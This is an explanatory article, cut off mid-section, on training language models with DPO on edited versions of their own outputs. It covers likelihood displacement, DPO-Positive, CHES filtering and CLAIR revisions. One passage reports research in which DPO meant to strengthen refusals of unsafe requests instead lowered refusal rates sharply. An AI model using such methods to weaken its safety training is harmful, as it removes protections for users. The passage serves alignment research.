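# Training language models on edited versions of their own outputs

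## Preference pairs and the ways an answer can be edited

Training on edited outputs is a way of adjusting a language model after its first, general training. A reviser (a person, a stronger model, or the model itself) corrects an answer that the model produced, often by changing only a few words. The developer then trains the model to favour the corrected text over the original. More commonly, developers take two answers written separately, ask a judge which is better, and train the model to favour that one. The same training algorithms accept either kind of data, but an edited answer shares most of its wording with the original, while two separately written answers may share very little.

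### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2}) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

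Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that picks an action in each situation. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

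Suppose a small policy is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and, for simplicity, each word is one token. The policy gives the opening "The capital of Australia is" a combined probability of 0.8, then gives "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.125. The wrong answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the right one 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10, so the policy gives the wrong answer four times as often.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. The developer supplies a target answer and adjusts the parameters to make it more probable, by minimising

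$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the Canberra sentence this loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30 (all logarithms here are natural). The word "Canberra" accounts for 2.08 of that and the five words before it for 0.22. SFT uses only the target, so nothing in the data marks "Sydney" as the mistake. The probability of "Sydney" falls only because raising the probability of "Canberra" leaves less for other words.

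### The DPO loss

A preference pair consists of one prompt $x$ and two answers, a chosen one $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected one $y_l$ (the "loser"). The usual algorithm for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from an older two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

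In the older method, developers first train a reward model $r(x,y)$ to score answers. They then look for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a coefficient $\beta$ setting the price of straying. That problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

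$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{with } \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference model, which is normally the policy before DPO began.

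Suppose "Canberra" is chosen, "Sydney" is rejected and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then raises the probability of the Canberra sentence from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers that of the Sydney sentence from 0.40 to 0.20, the log-ratios become 0.693 and −0.693. Their difference is 1.386, which multiplied by $\beta$ gives 0.139. Since $\sigma(0.139)$ is 0.535, the loss falls to 0.626.

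The loss would also be 0.626 if the probabilities of both sentences had fallen to 0.05. The right answer's probability would then have halved while the wrong one's fell to an eighth, and the DPO loss depends only on the fourfold ratio between those changes. A fall in the chosen answer's probability while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement.

### Five ways to build a pair

The DPO loss accepts any two texts with a label, so developers have a lot of freedom in where the texts come from. On the Australian question the main options look like this:

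| How the developer builds the pair | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes two answers and a judge ranks them | Australia's capital is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| Two other models write the answers and a judge ranks them | Canberra, not Sydney. | I believe it is Melbourne. |
| A stronger model writes a fresh answer, and the policy's sample counts as the worse one | Canberra has been the seat of federal government since 1927. | The capital of Australia is Sydney. |
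| A reviser edits the policy's sample | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| Someone inserts an error into a good answer | Canberra has been the seat of federal government since 1927. | Canberra has been the seat of federal government since 1972. |

In the original DPO recipe, people rank two of the policy's own samples. This fails when both samples contain the same mistake. If both wrongly say "Sydney", the judge has no correct answer to pick. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise this objection about models that describe images in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They also object to inserted errors, because these are not errors the policy was making. Training against an inserted "1972" does little to correct a policy whose actual mistake is "Sydney".

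Answers from other models are easy to get because public datasets contain many of them, but the chosen answer may be worse than what the policy would have written on its own. An answer from a stronger model avoids that problem, but it differs from the policy's sample in length, tone and detail as well as in accuracy.

In a preference pair made by editing, the policy's original output is the rejected text and the edited version is the preferred one. The editor corrects the mistake and changes as little else as possible. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, point out that a judge forms a preference between two existing texts, whereas an editor starts with one text and writes the second to improve on it, so no judge is needed. They call the resulting preference reliable by construction, which is true as long as the editor is competent. The editor can be a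 person, a stronger model (as in CLAIR, a revision method from 2024), or the policy itself, prompted with feedback on its first attempt.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares four of these constructions, all except the inserted error.

### Two senses of "on-policy"

Researchers don't all define "on-policy" and "off-policy" training text the same way. Zhao and colleagues call text on-policy only if it was sampled from the current model. They count everything else as off-policy, including human demonstrations, another model's answers and the same model's outputs from an earlier stage of training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts samples from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version of the model) as on-policy.

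Yang and colleagues ask instead how likely the text is. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, whoever wrote it. (Any such threshold has to allow for length. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion.)

The two senses mostly agree for ordinary samples. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that, in a check on 2,000 prompts, the starting policies in all cases gave their own samples higher probability than answers from other sources.

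An edited answer can be off-policy by origin but on-policy by likelihood. Nobody sampled "The capital of Australia is Canberra" from the policy, but the policy assigns it a probability of 0.10. An edit can also make an answer unlikely, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, and one very improbable word makes the whole answer improbable. If the policy had given "Canberra" a chance of one in a million, the corrected sentence would have been even less likely than that, despite sharing most of its wording with the original. Yang and colleagues judge that expert corrections are often off-policy by likelihood.

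### Counting the difference

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Turning the Sydney sentence into the Canberra sentence takes one substitution, so the distance is 1 if we count in words, or 7 if we count in characters. Turning the Sydney sentence into the stronger model's "Canberra has been the seat of federal government since 1927" takes 8 word edits, since only "the" and "of" can stay.

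Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either, so it ignores word order. The Sydney and Canberra sentences share 5 of 7 distinct words, which gives 0.71. The Sydney sentence and the stronger model's answer share 2 of 14, which gives 0.14.

Machine translation has its own version of edit distance, the translation edit rate (TER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues describe in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006). TER counts moving a block of words as one edit and divides the total number of edits by the length of the reference text. In one of their examples, a fluent translation matches the reference's meaning except for one missing word, but still needs 4 edits against a 13-word reference, a rate of 31%. None of these methods measures meaning, and they are useful mainly for telling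 edited pairs from independent ones. Snover and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair on 100 sentences translated from Arabic. The machine output was 49.6 edits per 100 words away from the closest of four independent human translations. When annotators instead corrected the output itself, trying to make few changes, it was 33.5 edits per 100 words away from the corrected version.

### From post-editing to Llama 3

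Translators produced edited pairs long before anyone trained a chat model on them. Post-editing, the correction of machine translations by hand, creates a before-and-after record as a by-product. In 1994, Knight and Chander's *Automated Postediting of Documents* proposed a program that would observe a human post-editor's corrections, detect recurring errors, and start making the same corrections. They built only a module that inserted "a", "an" and "the" into English text.

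Simard, Goutte and Isabelle (2007), in *Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*, applied the idea to data from the Canadian government's Job Bank, where up to 20 post-editors corrected machine-translated job advertisements. They trained a second translation system on fewer than 500,000 words to turn raw output into corrected output, and left the original translator unchanged. The second system cut the edit rate from 59.3 to 41.0 from French to English, and from 53.5 to 47.3 from English to French. In 2024, Berger and colleagues trained the translation model itself on post-edits as preference pairs.

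By then, human edits had also been used to train a large chat model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) describes showing annotators two answers from two different models and asking which was better and by how much. Annotators then improved the preferred answer, either by rewriting it themselves or by prompting the model with feedback. For some prompts this produced three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Only the edited and chosen answers form an edited pair in the sense used here. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues interpret the process as an attempt to widen the gap in quality, with no particular effort to keep the changes small.

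For the versions of Llama 3 that take images, Meta asked annotators to correct inaccuracies in the chosen answer because vision tasks tolerate few of them. Editing was optional, since annotators who edit complete fewer comparisons. To supplement these comparisons, the team used a language model to insert subtle errors into good answers, producing rejected ones. It also used the policy's own discarded samples as rejected answers, which were more on-policy.

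### Distribution shift, edit size and credit assignment

The experiments on edited pairs bear on three questions. One is distribution shift, the difference between the training text and the text the model produces. DPO and its relatives re-rank texts, and Berger and colleagues note that two improbable texts can be ranked correctly while both remain improbable. Their results are consistent with this. They trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual model, with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the answers. For English to German, which the model already handled well, IPO alone scored 97.18 on an automatic quality measure, against 97.01 for SFT on the post-edits. For English to Russian, where the model often translated its instructions instead of the source text before this training, IPO alone scored 72.90 and SFT scored 93.55. SFT followed by IPO scored 94.40.

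Edits can also go stale. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, trained the open model GPT-OSS 120B on human corrections of an older system's English-to-Hindi translations. The corrections were closer to the old system's output (average translation edit rate 0.426) than to the new model's (0.517). Plain DPO on them lowered the share of translations passing every quality check by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A modified loss that held the model to its own earlier answers, among other changes, raised the share by 14.9 points. The old corrections were also worse than the new model's translations in most respects, so DPO's failure here can't be explained only by wording that the new model was unlikely to produce.

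The right edit size is harder to settle, partly because "difference" can refer to wording or to quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues want the two texts to differ as little as possible outside the point at issue, while the Llama Team discarded pairs that annotators rated as close in quality. An edit can satisfy both policies, as when changing the single word "Sydney" to "Canberra" turns a wrong answer into a right one. The difficult cases are small edits that improve an answer only slightly and large rewrites that improve it a lot but also change everything else.

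Credit assignment means working out which parts of an answer made it better or worse. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of two whole answers and has no term for which words mattered. When independent answers differ in length, tone and layout as well as correctness, training may reward any of these differences. Edited pairs remove most of the irrelevant differences, but their two answers share most of their tokens, which may cause another problem. The Llama Team had a similar problem with formatting tokens, the markers that open and close a turn of conversation. When these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the model could repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, so the team excluded them. The team hypothesized that a token common to both answers creates a conflict, because the loss pushes its probability up in one answer and down in the other.

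## What the training loss does with two nearly identical answers

The Llama Team suspected that DPO pushes the probability of a token common to both answers up and down at once. Expanding the loss token by token shows that this happens only after the edit, and that tokens before the edit aren't pushed in either direction.

### The margin as a sum over tokens

Suppose the policy writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, home of the federal parliament", and a reviser changes "Sydney" to "Canberra". Let $m$ be the position of the changed word, $a$ the chosen word ("Canberra") and $b$ the rejected word ("Sydney"). At every other position $t$, both answers have the same word, $c_t$.

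DPO depends on the margin $M = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$, the difference between the two log-ratios. Each log-ratio is itself a sum over tokens, so we can subtract position by position. Write $\rho(c \mid s)$ for the log-ratio of a single token $c$ after the text $s$:

$$M = \underbrace{\sum_{t<m}\big[\rho(c_t \mid s_t) - \rho(c_t \mid s_t)\big]}_{\text{opening: exactly } 0} + \underbrace{\rho(a \mid s_m) - \rho(b \mid s_m)}_{\text{changed word}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t>m}\big[\rho(c_t \mid s_t^{a}) - \rho(c_t \mid s_t^{b})\big]}_{\text{ending}}$$

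Here $s_t$ is the prompt and everything before position $t$. After the edit, that text has two versions, $s_t^{a}$ containing "Canberra" and $s_t^{b}$ containing "Sydney".

The opening cancels because the same words follow the same text in both answers. The ending also has the same words in both answers, but they follow slightly different text, so their probabilities can differ and their terms stay in the sum.

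Training can widen the margin by changing the probability of the ending, even if the probability of the changed word stays the same. If training halves the probability of "parliament" in the Sydney sentence and alters nothing else, the margin grows by log 2, or 0.693. Doubling the probability of "Canberra" would have the same effect on the loss, but after the change to "parliament" the policy still answers "Sydney" as often as before.

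### What gradient each part receives

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor in front of the bracket is the same for every token. It starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows. The bracket splits into the same three parts as the margin.

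A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising a token's log-probability pushes its logit up by one minus its probability, and pushes each other token's logit down by that other token's probability. Both answers have the same text before the changed position, so the model's probabilities there are the same for both. These probabilities cancel when the loss raises the log-probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney", which leaves a push of +1 on "Canberra", −1 on "Sydney" and zero on every other token.

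The shared opening receives no gradient. Its probabilities may still drift, since all positions use the same parameters, but nothing in the loss controls the drift. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the policy gave a correct word in the opening a low probability, DPO does nothing to reinforce that word.

In the ending, DPO pushes "parliament" up in the Canberra sentence and down in the Sydney sentence. Both pushes could succeed if the network handled the two contexts separately. But the contexts differ by one word, so the network represents them similarly, and an adjustment made for one largely carries over to the other. In the extreme case, where both contexts share a single set of logits, the net push on "parliament" is

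$$(1 - p^{a}) - (1 - p^{b}) = p^{b} - p^{a}$$

where $p^{a}$ and $p^{b}$ are its probabilities after the Canberra and Sydney versions. If the policy gives it 0.9 after "Canberra" and 0.7 after "Sydney", the net push is −0.2. Training therefore makes a correct word less likely precisely because the policy already associated it with the right answer.

A fresh answer from a stronger model produces a very different gradient. If the chosen answer is "Canberra has been the seat of federal government since 1927", the two answers differ from the first word, so nothing cancels. DPO raises the probability of ten words, including "since" and "1927", and lowers the probability of eleven, including "The capital of", which contains no error. The conflict between similar contexts is weaker, but "Canberra" is only one of the 21 words whose probabilities the loss changes.

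### The Smaug analysis and DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyze preference pairs with a small edit distance, in *Smaug*. They found that the probability of the chosen answers fell during DPO on such pairs, and traced the fall to the shared ending. Their argument assumes that the policy already assigns each later word at least as high a probability after the correct word as after the wrong one, as with "parliament" above.

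In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used the same assumption to work out what happens at each position when the two answers differ by one word. After one DPO step, the probability of the words before the edit is unchanged, the chosen word at the edit is more likely, and each shared word after it is less likely, so the total drop grows with the length of the ending.

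In the Canberra example, the probabilities were 0.125 for "Canberra" and 0.5 for "Sydney", so a step of size one on the logits initially raises the log-probability of "Canberra" at a rate of 1 − 0.125 + 0.5 = 1.375. The log-probability of "parliament" falls at a rate of 0.04 if a single alternative word has all the remaining probability. About 35 words like "parliament" would cancel the gain. On this simplified account, a correction near the end of an answer is safer than the same correction near the start, because fewer words follow it.

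Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of short messages such as "1 week to my Birthday!". In one dataset the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In a second, each answer also included the word "sentiment", and in a third, the phrase "sentiment based on my judgement". Training made the chosen answer more likely in the single-word dataset and less likely in the other two, with a larger drop for the longer ending. When the researchers compared gradients word by word, they found that those for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words pointed in similar and in some cases almost identical directions.

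The same paper gives a condition that applies to any pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After a small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The chosen answer loses probability when the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient. If one answer is a light edit of the other, their gradients may be nearly equal, so the inner product may be slightly above or below that squared length. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, and in those cases both answers became less likely.

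The repair that Pal and colleagues proposed, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_w))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the background example, plain DPO gave a loss of 0.626 both when the probability of the short Canberra sentence rose from 0.10 to 0.20 and when it fell from 0.10 to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, DPO-Positive still gives 0.626 in the first case. In the second, the penalty is 5 × 0.693 = 3.466, which changes the margin from 1.386 to −2.079 and raises the loss to 0.80. This is higher than the starting loss of 0.693, so minimizing the loss no longer favors that outcome.

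When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise posts, DPO-Positive steadily raised the log-probability of the chosen summaries, as intended, whereas plain DPO lowered it. But the DPO-Positive penalty applies to the answer as a whole, so a large gain at the changed word can still offset losses at individual words in the ending.

### When the changed word itself becomes less likely

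In the analysis so far, the corrected word always becomes more likely and only the shared ending becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that the corrected word can become less likely too. They named this effect "likelihood displacement" and studied it in the smallest possible setting, with one prompt and answers of one token each.

Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to reply with a word such as "Yes" or "No". The researchers first fine-tuned three open models on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts and recorded the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training.

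| Model | Chosen over rejected | Average probability of the chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes after a space |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of the same answer, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. In the other rows, much of it went to words with a different or opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement. These pairs have no shared ending, so the Smaug argument can't explain the fall.

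The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token has its own list of numbers, its unembedding $W$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W, h \rangle$. DPO moves the hidden state along the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, which may raise a third token's logit more than the chosen token's.

An example with a three-word vocabulary in two dimensions shows this. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 3) and the policy learns to prefer "No" over "Never". The step direction is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1), and adding this once to the hidden state gives (0, 4).

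| Word | Unembedding | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.79 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Never | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.50 |

The step is at right angles to the unembedding of "No", so the logit of "No" doesn't change. The unembedding of "Yes" happens to point in the same direction as the step, so its logit rises by 2. The gap in log-probability between "No" and "Never" widens from 2 to 4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. But the probability of "No" also falls, from 0.79 to 0.50, while the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.11 to 0.50. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and subtracting one unembedding from the other removes much of what they have in common.

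The example keeps the unembeddings fixed. Real training also moves them, and that part of the update always favours the chosen word. With the numbers above, it would have a larger effect than the change in the hidden state. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the unembeddings move, the probability of a one-token chosen answer can't fall. Yuan and colleagues also held the hidden states fixed in their proof, which explains their more favourable result for single-token answers. The falls that Razin and colleagues measured show that in real models the change in the hidden state can have the larger effect.

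For edited pairs, both the choice of replacement word and its position therefore matter. On this account, changing "Never" to "No" is riskier than changing "Yes" to "No", although both are one-word edits.

### Edit distance and hidden-state similarity

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of risk, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and do the same for the rejected answer. Then

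$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k^{w},\; \sum_{k} h_k^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

where $h_k^{w}$ and $h_k^{l}$ are the hidden states just before token $k$ of each answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula has the same shape as the gradient condition above with the sign reversed, and it needs only one pass of the data through the model.

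To test it, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by various models to the same prompts, rated by GPT-4. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took 512 from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained separately on each set. In OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, sets with higher CHES scores always produced more displacement. Training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely, while training on high-scoring pairs made them much less likely.

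They then repeated the test with pairs ranked by edit distance, scaled for length, which did not predict displacement. The chosen answers became more likely at almost every point in that ranking, and the few falls were minor. Comparing only the final hidden states of the two answers did not predict displacement either. Similarity summed over the whole answer and measured against the chosen answer's own size did predict it.

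This doesn't refute the Smaug analysis, which concerned pairs that differ by very little. UltraFeedback consists of independent answers, and most pairs presumably differ by much more than one word. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes two exceptions. In one, "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" beat "Dan got coke out of the cooler", and in the other, both answers were "Female." Razin and colleagues accept that small edits caused displacement in controlled settings, but they object to using edit distance as a general warning sign.

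A toy calculation shows how a light edit might score on CHES. Suppose the hidden states of the chosen answer add up to (4, 0). A lightly edited partner might add up to (4, 1), which gives 16 − 16 = 0. An unrelated answer of similar length might add up to (1, 4), which gives 4 − 16 = −12. A rejected answer twice as long as the chosen one might add up to (8, 0), which gives 32 − 16 = 16. So a light edit scores higher than an unrelated answer of the same length, but an independent pair with a long rejected answer can score higher still. Razin and colleagues saw the same effect of length in real data and used a length-normalised version of CHES to filter pairs, but they did not measure CHES on a dataset of edited answers.

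### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests by training them with DPO on prompts from SORRY-Bench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back from training.

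Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and no one edited them. A judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. This is the original DPO recipe with on-policy samples, so the danger is not limited to edited answers, and sampling from the policy does not prevent it.

The trouble came from pairs in which both answers were refusals or neither was. For more than 70% of prompts both were refusals, so DPO had to make one refusal less likely and another more likely, much as it did with "Never" and "No". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. When the researchers instead trained on human-labelled pairs from SORRY-Bench, with answers from various other models, the chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall.

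An editor could easily create the risky kind of pair by polishing the tone of a refusal. Rewriting a harmful answer as a refusal would make the two answers more distinct, even if they shared many words.

### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, weighted by $\lambda$, to the DPO loss. In the Canberra example, with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO initially pushes "parliament" down with a force of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The SFT term pushes it up with a force of $0.1\lambda$, so any weight above 0.1 reverses the direction. The SFT term also reinforces the shared opening, which DPO leaves alone.

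Another remedy is to filter out the risky pairs. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term and filtering by length-normalised CHES both prevented the drop, and filtering raised refusals more. But the filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15%, but refusals fell again when they kept more. A developer who paid people to edit answers could hardly afford to discard at least 85% of the pairs, and the filter would be likely to remove lightly edited pairs in particular.

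DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues show that this raises the chosen answer's probability relative to DPO whenever the two gradients overlap, which they found in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. It usually also shrinks the margin, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. For an edited pair, the two pushes on the opening would no longer cancel completely. If $f$ were 0.95, 5% of DPO's upward push on those words would remain. The net push on "parliament" would be 0.1 − 0.3$f$, so DPO-Shift would still push that word down unless $f$ were a third or less.

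Preventing displacement does not guarantee better answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on a Llama-3-8B model trained with UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, they measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed opponent's, correcting for length.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate |
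|---|---|
| SFT model before preference training | 3.73% |
| Plain DPO | 9.37% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 4.25% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.16% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.13% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% |

Every established remedy in the table did worse than plain DPO. This may be because displacement often does little harm in general chat, where many answers are acceptable, as Razin and colleagues suggest. Many of UltraFeedback's chosen answers are also unremarkable, so keeping the policy close to them may do more harm than letting their probability fall. This second reason would not apply to a careful correction of the policy's own answer.

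Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which runs DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings, then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with close ratings. It also sorts the pairs from easy to hard, so the gain isn't due to SFT alone. The ratings measure quality rather than similarity of wording, so a one-word correction of a serious error would count as an easy pair and go to DPO, however similar the texts.

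Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, agree that filtering wastes useful pairs. Their method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. This check rules out the shortcut of lowering both probabilities. The method then combines the results into an update, without taking the gradient of a preference loss on the difficult pairs. They report gains over existing methods on several families of open models.

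Other work changes the loss. The loss in Anchored Preference Optimization specifies whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model, and *GAW-PO* (2026) weakens the penalty on rejected tokens where it would interfere with the preferred behaviour.

Few of these comparisons use minimally edited pairs. The most relevant are by Fodeh and colleagues, who trained Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to extract structured records from messages between patients and clinicians. The chosen answer was the correct record, and the rejected answer was the same record with a small, realistic error such as a confusable label. Averaged over six models and three accuracy scores, plain DPO did not improve on the SFT models it started from, and DPO-Positive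 added about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

TAB-PO, their own method, added 3.8 points. It combines DPO with an SFT term that applies only to tokens in the correct record that the policy gives a probability below 0.87. In a test on one model, lowering this threshold to 0.25 cut the average score by 18 points. Some of the gain may come from extra supervised training on the correct records, but the result still fits the token-by-token account, since the SFT term applies to uncertain words in the opening as well as those after the edit.

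## An experiment comparing revised answers with freshly generated ones

Testing whether an edited answer makes better training data than a fresh one requires changing how the preference pairs are built and keeping everything else the same. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came close to this in 2024. They built four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts, trained the same policy on each, and concluded that small, relevant differences between the two answers in a pair were a major cause of improvement. Their results favour the revised answers, but could have other explanations.

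### How GPT-4-turbo revised the answers

The method is called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt from UltraFeedback. GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model, then revises that answer, and the revision becomes the chosen answer.

The researchers prompted GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve" a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. GPT-4-turbo first reasoned about what to change, then wrote the new version, copying every part that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. That left about 29,000 pairs.

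D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print one example in full. A user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama's answer counts two Parisian restaurants in one paragraph and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo corrects the wrong count by changing a single character, but it also rewords most of the other sentences, adds a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and deletes the question at the end. A policy trained on this pair learns to prefer all of those changes along with the corrected count.

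### The three comparison sets

In the on-policy judge set, Llama writes two answers to each prompt and GPT-4-turbo picks the better one, using the same three criteria as in the revision prompt. Because GPT-4-turbo writes none of the answers, comparing this set with CLAIR gives an idea of what the stronger model's writing adds.

The off-policy judge set contains answers that other models had already written for UltraFeedback, along with their existing ratings. About 80% of the chosen answers came from models that ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous models.

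In the Stronger Preferred set, GPT-4-turbo writes a fresh answer, which automatically counts as better than Llama's. GPT-4-turbo also writes the chosen answer in CLAIR, but there it starts from Llama's answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed Stronger Preferred to separate the benefit of a small contrast between the two answers from the benefit of a stronger writer.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

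A preference label records which answer is better, but not whether either is good. Suppose the chosen answers score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, while the policy's own answers already score 9. Making the chosen answers more likely would then make the policy worse. DPO doesn't account for this because its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore proposed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each answer's probability should move. The two main members, written for a single pair, are

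$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l)\big)$$

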